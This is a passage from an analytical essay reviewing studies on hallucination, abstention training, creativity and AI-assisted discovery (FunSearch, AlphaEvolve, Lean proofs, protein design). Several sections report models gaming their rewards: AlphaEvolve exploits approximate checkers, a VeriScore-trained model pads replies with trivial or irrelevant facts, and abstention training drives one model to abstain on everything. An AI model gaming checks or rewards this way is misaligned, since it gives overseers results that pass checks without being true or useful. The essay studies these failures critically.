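| DoLa | −2.5% to −1% for Llama 1B; −1% to −0.5% for Llama 8B, Llama 70B and Qwen-Coder; −2.5% to +3% for Mistral | About −8% for Llama 1B; −3% to −2% for Llama 8B and Mistral |
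| Retrieval | Between −5% and +3%, depending on the model | Not tested |

Convergent creativity barely changed with any of the methods.

Chain of Verification mostly raised the divergent scores, but it should have lowered them if suppressing hallucination always suppressed invention. However, Banerjee and colleagues did not measure hallucination in these runs. They relied on earlier evidence that the methods make models more factual. A story contains few factual claims to correct, and they suspect that the retrieval system often fetched irrelevant passages, because Codeforces presents its problems as short stories and the collection was mostly technical material. The experiment therefore shows how three techniques affect creativity scores, but it leaves open whether reduced hallucination contributed to those effects.

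Most of the effects are also small. Mistral's score rose and fell by two or three per cent under a single method as the number of banned techniques changed, which is as large as many of the differences between methods. The divergent scores are also only rough measures of creativity. A list of words in random order would get a nearly perfect score for varied word sequences, and longer stories tend to score lower because phrases recur.

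Banerjee and colleagues suggest that Chain of Verification helps because asking questions stops a model from settling on its first idea, as it does with people. They did not test which of the four steps was responsible, so a model that rewrote its draft without checking anything might have improved as much.

To investigate DoLa further, they trained small classifiers on the model's internal activity to predict whether a program would score high on divergent creativity. Activity in the early layers, which DoLa subtracts, predicted this better than activity in the late layers. They then modified DoLa to strengthen the five layers most associated with creativity and weaken the five least associated with it. This raised divergent scores in the Llama and Qwen-Coder models they tried, without reducing convergent creativity. A classifier trained on Llama's programs didn't help Qwen-Coder, so each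 model needed its own.

This complements Glazer and colleagues' finding that some components help stories and hurt trivia answers. Both results suggest that a crude intervention can reduce creativity as a side effect, but not that every method must.

### Counting different right answers

*Shakespearean Sparks* (He, Zhang and Cheng, 2025) measured both hallucination and creativity and found that they rose together. The study used four Llama models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and asked each question 50 times. The questions came from collections of quiz questions and Google searches, and each had at least three accepted answers.

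Their definitions are narrow. Any wrong answer counts as a hallucination, and creativity is the number of different right answers, with answers of similar meaning grouped together. Suppose you ask a model 50 times what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. It answers 30 times that nothing happens, 10 times that the seeds pass through your system, and 10 times that a watermelon will grow in your stomach. Its hallucination score is 10/50, or 20%, and its creativity score is 2.

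When He and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0, the creativity and hallucination scores both went up. They also report that larger models tended to score higher on both, and conclude that "creativity always comes with hallucination".

The temperature result is real but unsurprising, because a higher temperature spreads a model's draws over more answers, both right and wrong. Temperature is therefore a poor tool for separating the two, and we can infer little from the result about tools that treat right and wrong answers differently. The definitions don't require a trade-off either. A model that divided its 50 replies among three correct answers would have a creativity score of 3 and no hallucinations.

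Calling this creativity is also odd, because the accepted answers to a quiz question are often different names for the same thing. A model could score higher by sometimes answering "JFK" instead of "John F. Kennedy". He and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't fully capture novelty or originality in open-ended tasks.

They also had the models answer from earlier layers as well as the last, and combined the two scores with equal weight. The last layer often did not have the best combined score. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, layer 8 of 32 scored best on both sets of questions. So even by these measures, the number of errors that accompany a given variety of right answers depends on which layer produces the answer.

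### Rewarding "I don't know"

Training can teach a model to abstain, but the model will also withhold some right answers unless it can distinguish them from wrong ones.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" earned an amount r that they varied. A guess with a chance p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so guessing scores higher on average than "I don't know" only if p is above (1 + r)/2. The table shows the results for Qwen-3-4B, the larger model.

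| Reward for abstaining | Guessing pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

With four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so a reward of −0.5 for abstaining gives a model no reason to abstain, and it never did. The highest reward reduced wrong answers by 17 percentage points, but it also reduced right answers by 17 points. Jha and colleagues describe moderate rewards as reducing errors without severe losses of accuracy, which is more favorable than this row supports.

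The smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, got fewer than half of the questions right before training. When abstaining earned a reward of 0.3, it learned to abstain on every question. That is the best policy for a model that is right less than 65% of the time and can't tell which of its answers are right. The test sets had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

Training Granite on competition mathematics had a different result. With a reward of −0.25, its share of right answers rose from 46% to 66%, its share of wrong answers fell from 54% to 34%, and it never abstained. It made fewer errors because it got better at mathematics. Errors that come from a badly learned rule can decline like this without narrowing the range of questions the model answers, but errors about a stranger's birthday can't, because there is no rule to learn.

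Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, tried to remove wrong answers without losing right ones. They first worked out why fixed rewards make models too cautious. The usual training method samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, abstaining always earns more than average. Early in training, this was the most common kind of group among those that affect whether a model abstains, so the model also began abstaining on questions it could have learned to answer. In one setting the model ended up abstaining on everything, and it stopped learning because all its answers earned the same reward.

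Their method, KARL, changes the reward from question to question. If at least one answer in the group is right, the model evidently has some chance of answering correctly, so a right answer earns 1 and both errors and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstaining earns 1 and an error earns −1. In a first stage, half of the training questions reward only right answers, so that the model keeps attempting answers. They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 19,200 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. They also tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks.

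| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Llama | 38.7% → 42.7% | 55.3% → 16.7% | 6.0% → 40.6% |
| Natural Questions, Qwen | 23.0% → 26.3% | 44.5% → 24.2% | 32.5% → 49.5% |
| GSM8K, Llama | 83.7% → 86.1% | 15.8% → 12.6% | 0.5% → 1.3% |
| GSM8K, Qwen | 89.1% → 90.4% | 10.4% → 9.2% | 0.5% → 0.4% |
| BBH, Llama | 64.3% → 62.5% | 33.6% → 26.2% | 2.1% → 11.3% |
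| BBH, Qwen | 67.5% → 67.8% | 26.7% → 24.8% | 5.8% → 7.4% |

Gao and colleagues count every wrong answer as a hallucination, including arithmetic errors. On the factual questions, Llama's wrong answers fell by more than two thirds and its right answers increased. Reasoning held up in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, Llama lost 1.8 points on BBH.

Comparing KARL with the untrained model understates how many right answers were lost through abstention. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama by the same method but rewarded only right answers, it got 56.3% of Natural Questions right and 43.7% wrong. KARL therefore gave about 14 fewer right answers and 27 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. Some of those 14 were presumably lucky guesses, which a user couldn't have distinguished from wrong guesses.

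A fixed reward of 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error had a more worrying effect on reasoning. Llama's score on BBH fell from 64.3% to 53.4%. But its wrong answers also fell, from 33.6% to 18.5%, and it abstained on 28.1% of the tasks. It may still have been able to solve many of those. Finding out whether the model lost the ability or only withheld its answers requires a second test in which it has to answer.

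### Longer answers

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) ran that second test in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, and also looked at open-ended requests. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on requests that people had sent to chatbots, and collected web pages for each request in advance. A larger model compared the whole reply with the most relevant passages and scored it 1 if nothing in it contradicted them and 0 otherwise. A correct answer and "I don't know" both scored 1, because neither contradicted the passages. Training also penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour. The easiest way to raise its score was therefore to keep the correct answers and replace the doubtful ones.

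For short questions, Chen and colleagues counted wrong answers as hallucinations. For long replies, they split each reply into separate claims and counted those that retrieved documents did not support. The larger model's hallucination rate fell from 60.6% to 27.6% on short questions and from 61.9% to 37.5% on long replies. When they told the model to answer every short question, its accuracy was slightly higher than before training, at 20.6% instead of 20.2% on one set and 48.8% instead of 48.2% on the other. It had learned to withhold answers, with no measurable loss of knowledge.

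Its biographies changed in a similar way. Before training, an average biography contained 30.0 claims, of which 8.8 were correct. Afterwards it contained 13.6 claims, of which 8.6 were correct. The biographies lost more than half their claims, but nearly all the lost claims were false.

Most reasoning and programming scores stayed the same or rose. The larger model went from 62.4% to 66.4% on BBH and from 83.5% to 86.1% on a programming test, but the smaller one fell from 60.9% to 58.5% on BBH. On AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges replies to open-ended requests, the larger model's score hardly changed, going from 54.7 to 53.9.

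A different reward did make the answers worse. Chen and colleagues also trained the larger model to maximise the share of its claims that documents supported, a measure called VeriScore. Hallucination in long replies fell to 40.6%, but the AlpacaEval score dropped to 42.2. The model had raised its share of supported claims by writing trivially true general statements and adding correct facts that had nothing to do with the request. The model trained with the simpler reward hallucinated at a similar rate but scored almost 12 points higher on AlpacaEval, so the loss came from the reward and not from the lower hallucination rate.

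The simpler reward also led the model to write very short, uninformative replies when the penalty for drifting was too weak, as Parakhin found with Bing. Chen and colleagues stopped training whenever the score on any of their ten general tests fell by more than 10%, so their good results partly reflect when they stopped.

AlpacaEval measures helpfulness, and the study did not test whether the model could still write surprising or varied stories. The best evidence that training can reduce hallucination without harming other abilities therefore covers reasoning, code and general conversation, but not fiction.

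### The models that lead today

All of these experiments used small or fairly old models. Only the leading companies can retrain their own models, but outsiders can compare how often those models guess with how well they do at other tasks.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test for this purpose. Its original version has 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software. The model has no search tool, and its instructions are to answer only if it is confident. If c is the number of correct answers, p the number of partly correct ones, i the number of incorrect ones and a the number of abstentions, then:

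hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate here is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of those it fails to answer correctly, not the share of all its answers that are false. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 20, while another gets 20 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 60. Both make 20 false statements, but the first has a hallucination rate of 50% (20 of 40) and the second 25% (20 of 80). A very knowledgeable model can therefore have a high rate even if it makes few false statements.

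In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that a model's general ability did not reliably predict its hallucination rate. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39% each, but hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of questions correctly but had a lower hallucination rate, 26%. They also found that some models guessed often despite ranking high overall across ten other tests.

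A year later the differences were just as large. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The table shows these rates beside Artificial Analysis' overall score for each model. The scores are from November, except Argon's, which is from October.

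| Model | Hallucination rate | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 59 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 50 |

Astra and Carbon are two points apart overall, though one guesses five times as readily as the other. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first in November, followed by Astra and Gemini 4 Neon.

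The comparison is no longer independent, however, because the hallucination test is now part of the overall score. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives the test a weight of 15%, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for not hallucinating. If the 5% is based on 100 minus the hallucination rate, it added about 4.5 points to Carbon's score in October and 2.5 to that of Opus 5.5. Carbon led Opus by 59 points to 58 that month, and would have been behind without those points.

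Carbon's other results in October don't have this problem. It had the highest score on a set of scientific research tasks and on a set of very hard questions that mix reasoning and knowledge. A model that rarely guesses can therefore be among the best at convergent work. We can't tell from the ranking how Carbon would have done if Google had let it guess more, because these models differ in size, data and much else. None of the nine tests in the overall score involves writing a poem or a story.

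### When variety shrinks for other reasons

Testing the effect on fiction would also be difficult because post-training tends to make a model's writing more uniform, even if nobody is trying to make it more factual. A researcher who compared a base model with a chatbot made from it might find that the chatbot hallucinates less and writes duller stories, and wrongly conclude that reducing hallucination made the stories duller.

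*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) documented the uniformity, both within each model and across models from different companies. In one example, the researchers asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most replies described time as either a river or a weaver. Avoiding factual errors is a poor explanation for this, because a metaphor can't be a factual error.

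*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on the people who rate answers during post-training. Raters tend to prefer familiar text, even when a less familiar answer is just as good. Suppose the reward for an answer y is its true quality plus α × log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model gave it before this training and α measures the raters' taste for the familiar. If β is the strength of the penalty for drifting, the best policy gives equally good answers probabilities proportional to

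p(y)^(1 + α/β)

This has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5. In the earlier soup example, the word "thin" would then rarely appear, even though it is as good a word as "hot" and just as factual.

A fair experiment would therefore need a comparison model that had the same kind of post-training without the reward for accuracy. Chen and colleagues came close to this by training a copy of Qwen3-8B with a reward for general quality, as judged by another language model. Its hallucination rate in long replies rose from 61.9% to 65.4%, and it scored almost the same in open-ended conversation as the copy they had trained to avoid contradictions. The experiment would have been mostly complete if they had also counted how many different stories each copy could write.

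Zhang and colleagues recovered some of the lost variety by changing only the prompt. They asked for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of a single joke. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did, and it did not reduce the models' factual accuracy.

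## Does solving an unsolved problem need guesses that may be false?

Unlike the reasoning tests in those experiments, open problems have no answer key, so a solver has to propose solutions that may be wrong. The case for linking hallucination with discovery is therefore strongest for these problems. Suppose a model has 1,000 ideas for new antibiotics, each with a 1% chance of working. About ten will work, but a filter that blocks every idea less than 50% likely to work will block all 1,000.

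When programmers on the forum Hacker News discussed the work of Kalai and colleagues, one objected that nobody can immediately prove, or even make sense of, some of the sentences a model produces, but that every so often one of those sentences is "the stroke of brilliance we are looking for".

### Conjecture and blind variation

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that no logical method leads from observations to new theories. Scientists propose a theory that goes beyond their evidence, work out what it predicts, and try to refute it. Popper preferred bold theories, even though they are less likely to be true. A scientist who always chose the most probable statement would say very little. For example, "planets move in ellipses" can't be more probable than "planets move in closed curves", because every ellipse is a closed curve. But the claim about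 ellipses is more specific, and a few measurements could refute it.

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell described creative thought as blind variation and selective retention, by analogy with natural selection. As in Bown's account, a thinker searches blindly and keeps what works. Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist who spent decades developing Campbell's theory, later expressed it as a formula. In one version, the creativity of an idea is

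c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

where p is how likely the idea was to occur to the person at the start, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how far the person already knew that it would be useful. All three run from 0 to 1. An unlikely idea (p = 0.1) that works perfectly (u = 1) and whose success was hard to foresee (v = 0.2) scores 0.72. If the person was certain from the start that it would work, v is 1 and the score is zero. By this definition, a filter that passes only certainties passes nothing creative. But the formula gives no credit for being wrong either, because an idea that turns out to be useless also scores zero.

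In principle, a solver can prove a mathematical theorem without guessing. A program could start from the axioms and apply every valid rule in every possible order, writing down only true theorems, and it would eventually reach any theorem that has a proof. But with ten possible moves at each step and a proof of 50 steps, it may have to go through 10⁵⁰ sequences first. A practical solver has to guess which steps will lead to a proof, and most of those guesses will fail. The experimental sciences lack even the exhaustive method, because deduction from existing data usually can't determine what an untested drug will do.

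### A candidate is not an assertion

The accounts of Popper, Campbell and Simonton all require people to propose ideas that may be false, but not to present those ideas as true. Similarly, mathematicians deliberately write down falsehoods in proofs by contradiction. To prove that there is no largest prime number, a mathematician supposes that there is one and derives a contradiction, without asserting that a largest prime exists.

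Conjectures work similarly. For years, computer scientists relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that the time to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. Many papers proved that some other problem was hard if the hypothesis was true. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that it is false. Those papers are now much less interesting, but their theorems are still correct because they include the hypothesis as a condition.

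Researchers can also state how likely they think a guess is to be true. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though a proposed solution is easy to check. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that the failure of the Exponential Time Hypothesis lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that a related proof in November raised it to 96%. If P turns out to equal NP, he will have guessed wrong without presenting a falsehood as established.

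Even Jiang and colleagues, who argue that hallucination has creative value, divide the methods for using it into a divergent phase that produces candidates and a convergent phase that assesses them.

A model can still hallucinate while proposing an idea, because proposals usually come with reasons, and the reasons are assertions. For example, a model might suggest testing a diabetes drug against Alzheimer's disease and cite a clinical trial that never took place. The idea may still be worth testing even though the model fabricated the trial.

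### Programs that test every guess

Engineers have built systems in which a language model produces candidates and a separate checker accepts or rejects them. The checker can be a program, an experiment or a person. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes an early success, Google DeepMind's FunSearch.

One of its problems was about cap sets. Take all the points whose coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2, on a grid that wraps around, so that one step beyond 2 leads back to 0. A cap set is a collection of these points with no three in a line. With eight coordinates there are 3⁸, or 6,561, points, and the largest cap set anyone had found contained 496. FunSearch worked in a loop:

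1. People wrote a short program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a line. They left the model to write the function that sets the priorities.
2. The system showed the model earlier versions of that function, sorted by score, and asked for a better one.
3. It ran each new version, discarded any that crashed or took too long, and scored the others by the size of the cap set they built.
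4. It stored the working versions and used the best of them in later prompts.

A search of this kind took on the order of a million attempts and found a cap set of 512 points. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a computer can confirm the result by checking 130,816 pairs. Most of the model's functions were useless, but each bad one used only a little computing time.

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, edits whole programs and needs thousands of attempts rather than millions. One task was to arrange as many equal balls as possible so that they all touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. On a flat table, six coins fit around a seventh. In 11 dimensions the record was 592 balls, and AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593. The checker compared the distances in exact whole-number arithmetic, so rounding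 errors could not cause it to miss an overlap. Across more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

A long search is also likely to find any weakness in its checker. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes trying AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reports that it exploited checkers that tested a condition only approximately. For instance, if a checker tests a curve only at certain points, the search may produce a curve that meets the condition at those points but not between them.

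These systems work best when the answer is an object that a program can inspect. The 512 points prove that a cap set of that size exists, but they don't show that a set of 513 is impossible. Showing that something doesn't exist requires a proof, and proofs are harder to check than lists of points.

### Proofs that a computer checks

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI published AI-written proofs of a statement of this kind, VP ≠ VNP. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both add up products that take one number from each row and column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. A 20 × 20 table has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products, but a shortcut computes the determinant in a few thousand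 steps. The question was whether the permanent also has an efficient shortcut that uses only additions and multiplications, as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains.

It doesn't. Anthropic's proof shows that for an n × n table the number of steps must be at least

2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

for some positive constant c. An efficient method would take at most about nᵏ steps for some fixed k, and nᵏ equals 2^(k × log n) when the logarithm is to base 2. Since (log n)^(4/3) is log n multiplied by (log n)^(1/3), and that second factor grows without limit, the bound eventually exceeds nᵏ whatever k is. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. According to Aaronson, the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps.

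No computer could confirm this by trying every possible shortcut, because there are infinitely many. So both companies also wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small core program accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic's version fills 324 files and about 73,000 lines. Aaronson thinks such a check gives far more certainty than journals normally demand. The number of dead ends the model explored doesn't affect the check.

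Lean can also be used only after the search is over. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a model found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then wrote the Lean versions. Lean certified these finished arguments, whereas FunSearch's checker guided the search by scoring every attempt.

Someone still has to confirm that the Lean statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at a glance but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any proof of it.

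The same problem arose on a larger scale in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. By Xena's count, 290 of the results came with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem. Still, it would be false to describe those main theorems as "checked in Lean", even though Lean checked the code correctly.

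*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the 722 papers covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems OpenAI gave the model, a success rate of 9%. OpenAI had to withdraw three of the proofs and repair 14 others. None of the withdrawn papers had Lean code.

People can also do the checking. An OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas, which they verified and then simplified.

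A correct result may still be useless. In a public project that began on 22 November, AI agents are working on P versus NP, and a claim counts only if it passes Lean. Maier (2026) reports in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* that after about twenty hours the agents had produced 457 checked lemmas, small theorems meant as steps towards a larger one. All of them are true, but that doesn't mean the answer is any closer, because Lean doesn't measure how useful a lemma is.

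### Proteins that networks "hallucinate"

Hallucination is the name of a method in protein design. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues (2021), in *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*, started from random chains and used a neural network that predicts how far apart each pair of amino acids will be after folding. For a random chain, the predictions are spread across many distances. The researchers changed one amino acid at a time and mostly kept changes that narrowed the predictions. Eventually the network confidently predicted a definite shape for a chain that had never existed.

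Anishchenko and colleagues then had bacteria make 129 of these proteins. *Possibilities of Using De Novo Design for Generating Diverse Functional Food Enzymes*, a later review, reports that 62 dissolved and had the predicted kind of structure. Anishchenko's team used a stricter standard and counted 27 that formed uniform molecules whose measurements fitted the design. They worked out the detailed structures of three proteins, all of which closely matched the predictions.

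Here too, a search can raise the checker's score without improving the result. Researchers repeated the method with AlphaFold, a more accurate structure predictor, and tried to make 150 of the proteins, but most would not dissolve. In *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN*, they kept the designed shapes but had another network choose new amino acids, and 73 of 96 proteins dissolved. In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) crystallized seven designs, whose structures typically differed from the computer models by 0.6 ångström, less than the width of an atom.

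Getting a protein to do something useful is harder than getting it to fold. *De novo design of luciferases using deep learning* used hallucination to design enzymes that give off light. The researchers screened 7,648 designs, and three worked.

Many protein designers have since moved to diffusion models such as RFdiffusion (2023), which turn random noise into a protein backbone in small steps. A second network then generates amino acid sequences for the backbone. Researchers discard the sequences that AlphaFold doesn't predict will fold correctly and test some of the rest in the laboratory. BindCraft (2025), which designs proteins that attach to a chosen target, still adjusts a sequence to improve AlphaFold's predictions for it, much as the original method did.

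None of this shows that hallucination in the usual sense is useful. An amino acid sequence is neither true nor false. The designers' claim that it will fold into a particular shape may be false, but they treat that claim as a prediction to test.

### Invented descriptions of molecules

In *Can Hallucinations Help?*, Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025) report more direct evidence that falsehoods can be useful. They gave seven language models molecules written as lines of text (ethanol is CCO) and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the molecule stops HIV from replicating. They also asked the questions with a model's description of the molecule in words added. These descriptions were often wrong.

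Suppose we pair a molecule that has the property with one that doesn't. The score is the percentage of such pairs in which the model rates the molecule with the property as more likely to have it. Random guessing would score 50. The table gives averages over five sets of molecules. The accurate text comes from PubChem, a chemical database. The last column shows the best result with descriptions by Llama-3, ChemLLM or GPT-4o.

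| Model answering | Notation only | With accurate text | With model-written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.2 | 60.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7 | 64.1 | 57.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 56.6 | 62.3 | 59.4 |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 44.1 | 45.5 | 53.7 |
| ChemLLM-7B | 46.3 | 54.7 | 51.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.0 | 65.0 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o | 49.9 | 56.1 | 55.3 |

The largest gain is Llama-3.1's, from 41.7 to 57.5, but 41.7 is worse than chance. Reversing the model's ratings would have given 58.3 without any description. Falcon3-Mamba, the only model that did better with model-written text than with accurate text, also scored below chance without a description, and reversing its ratings would have given 55.9. These two models seem to have handled the bare notation badly, and any English text about chemistry might have helped them.

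The accurate PubChem text beat the best model-written text for the other six models. That comparison isn't entirely fair, because the PubChem text includes the compound's names, which may help a model use information about the drug from its training data. But the model-written descriptions didn't reliably beat having no description either. Of the 21 combinations of answering model and describing model that Yuan and colleagues highlight, only 12 improved on the notation alone.

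Yuan and colleagues suggest that false descriptions act as "implicit counterfactuals", alternative scenarios that help a model identify relevant patterns. They collected 18,872 cases in which a description made Falcon3-Mamba more confident of a right answer than any of the comparison prompts did, and 85% of these descriptions misdescribed the molecule's structure. They don't give the figure for descriptions that didn't help. If it was also about 85%, the errors made no difference. Raising the temperature made the descriptions less accurate, but the scores varied by less than three points and in no consistent direction.

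The study had no control with irrelevant text or with a description of a different molecule, so its results show that extra text sometimes helps weak predictors, but not that the false statements cause the improvement. A better test would correct the false statements in each description, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the predictions got worse. Even if they did, a developer could keep the descriptions inside the system and give users only the predictions, with a measured error rate.

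### When the checker makes mistakes

Lean rejects almost every bad proof. Most checkers are less reliable, and when good candidates are rare, even a small error rate matters a lot.

Suppose that a model produces 100,000 candidates and one in 1,000 is good. That makes 100 good candidates and 99,900 bad ones. If the checker passes every good candidate and 1% of the bad ones, 1,099 get through, of which 100, or about 9%, are good. In general:

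share of passing candidates that are good = g × s ÷ (g × s + (1 − g) × f)

where g is the share of all candidates that are good, s is the share of good candidates that pass, and f is the share of bad ones that pass. In each row of this table, every good candidate passes.

| Good candidates | Bad candidates that pass | Good among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 90.9% |
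| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% | 99.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 50.3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.01% |

The checker in the first row is still valuable because it reduces the candidates for the next test from 100,000 to 1,099 without losing a good one. But a company that announced all 1,099 as discoveries would be making 999 false assertions.

A second test that also passes 1% of bad candidates raises the share of good ones to 90.9% (second row), but only if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. If both tests rely on the same flawed software, the same 999 bad candidates may pass twice. The light-emitting enzymes show why a second test matters. Only three of the 7,648 designs were good, so a screen that wrongly passed 1% of the others would have produced about 76 false successes.

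A checker also avoids the limit that Uzunoglu and colleagues derived for the ratio of discoveries to falsehoods, because that limit depends on what the training data makes probable, and an experiment adds evidence that the data lacked. In the example, the checker improves the ratio from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 11.

The fourth row shows why a more factual model could help even with speculative work. More of a model's proposals should be good if they rest on real trials and real chemistry instead of invented ones. If the share of good proposals rose from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the share of good candidates among those that pass the same checker would rise from 9% to 50%.

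### When checking is slow or missing

FunSearch could make a million attempts because each test was quick. A laboratory that can test ten compounds a year would need a century to test 1,000 candidates, so it has to rely much more on the model's ranking of them. If the model describes every candidate with the same confidence, that ranking is useless. Accurate confidence therefore makes a model better at discovery in fields where testing is slow.

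A further problem in biology is that a model's output can become part of the evidence researchers use to check ideas. *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (Öz, 2026) describes how Thomas Burger, a computational biologist at Grenoble Alpes University, examined ten possible uses of generative AI in biological research. Burger distinguishes output that an experiment will later test from synthetic data that researchers use directly as evidence. If a model picks the wrong drug candidates for testing, a laboratory wastes money or misses a drug that would have worked, but a model that fills gaps in the measurements can make the data show an effect that doesn't exist.

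Suppose a protein has an average level of 10 in the blood of both patients and healthy people, but half of each group's measurements are missing. A model trained on earlier studies in which patients had higher levels fills in the patients' missing values with 12 and the healthy people's with 10. The average is now 11 for patients and 10 for healthy people, and a statistical test may report a difference that came entirely from the model. Rechecking the calculation won't reveal the mistake. Someone has to measure the missing samples, or at least know which numbers the model supplied.

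Burger told Öz that the greater worry is usually real data that a model has distorted somewhere in a long chain of processing, because no single false finding stands out. The distortion can also hide a real effect. Some systems flag output that may be wrong. AlphaFold 3's developers reported that it can hallucinate structure in parts of a protein that have no fixed shape, but often gives those parts low confidence scores.

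Burger had not considered before whether a hallucination could lead to a discovery, but he thought it possible. He compared it to a lucky accident in the laboratory and said the result would need the same validation whatever its origin.

Some guesses may never be validated. If a model suggests that plague emptied a medieval village, there may be no surviving document that confirms or contradicts it. A historian can still use the suggestion as a reason to look for graves or tax records. But if the model invents a date for the last family's departure and presents it as fact, historians may have no way to correct it.

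## Should code completion and news summaries simply be factual?

Most people don't use language models to find new theorems or proteins. A programmer wants the name of the function that reads a file, and a commuter wants to know what the government announced this morning. Both want a correct report of something that already exists. An invented function or announcement is useless to them, and they often can't spot it, because people tend to ask about things they don't know. On this argument, code completion and news summaries should simply be factual, whether or not stories and hypotheses should be.

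Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) take a similar view of code in *We Have a Package for You!*. They write that randomness makes a model's output more novel and creative, which people want from many kinds of text but less from programs, where accuracy matters more. The argument holds for part of what code completion and news summary tools do, but much of a program is new, and a good summary doesn't just copy its source.

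### Fixed and free parts of a program

Suppose a shopkeeper has a list of daily sales, called `sales`, and asks a coding assistant to smooth out the weekly pattern and find the longest run of rising days. The assistant writes this Python program:

```python
import statistics

def longest_rise(values):
    # Returns the day on which the longest rise began.
    best = run = 0
    for before, after in zip(values, values[1:]):
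        run = run + 1 if after > before else 0
        best = max(best, run)
    return best

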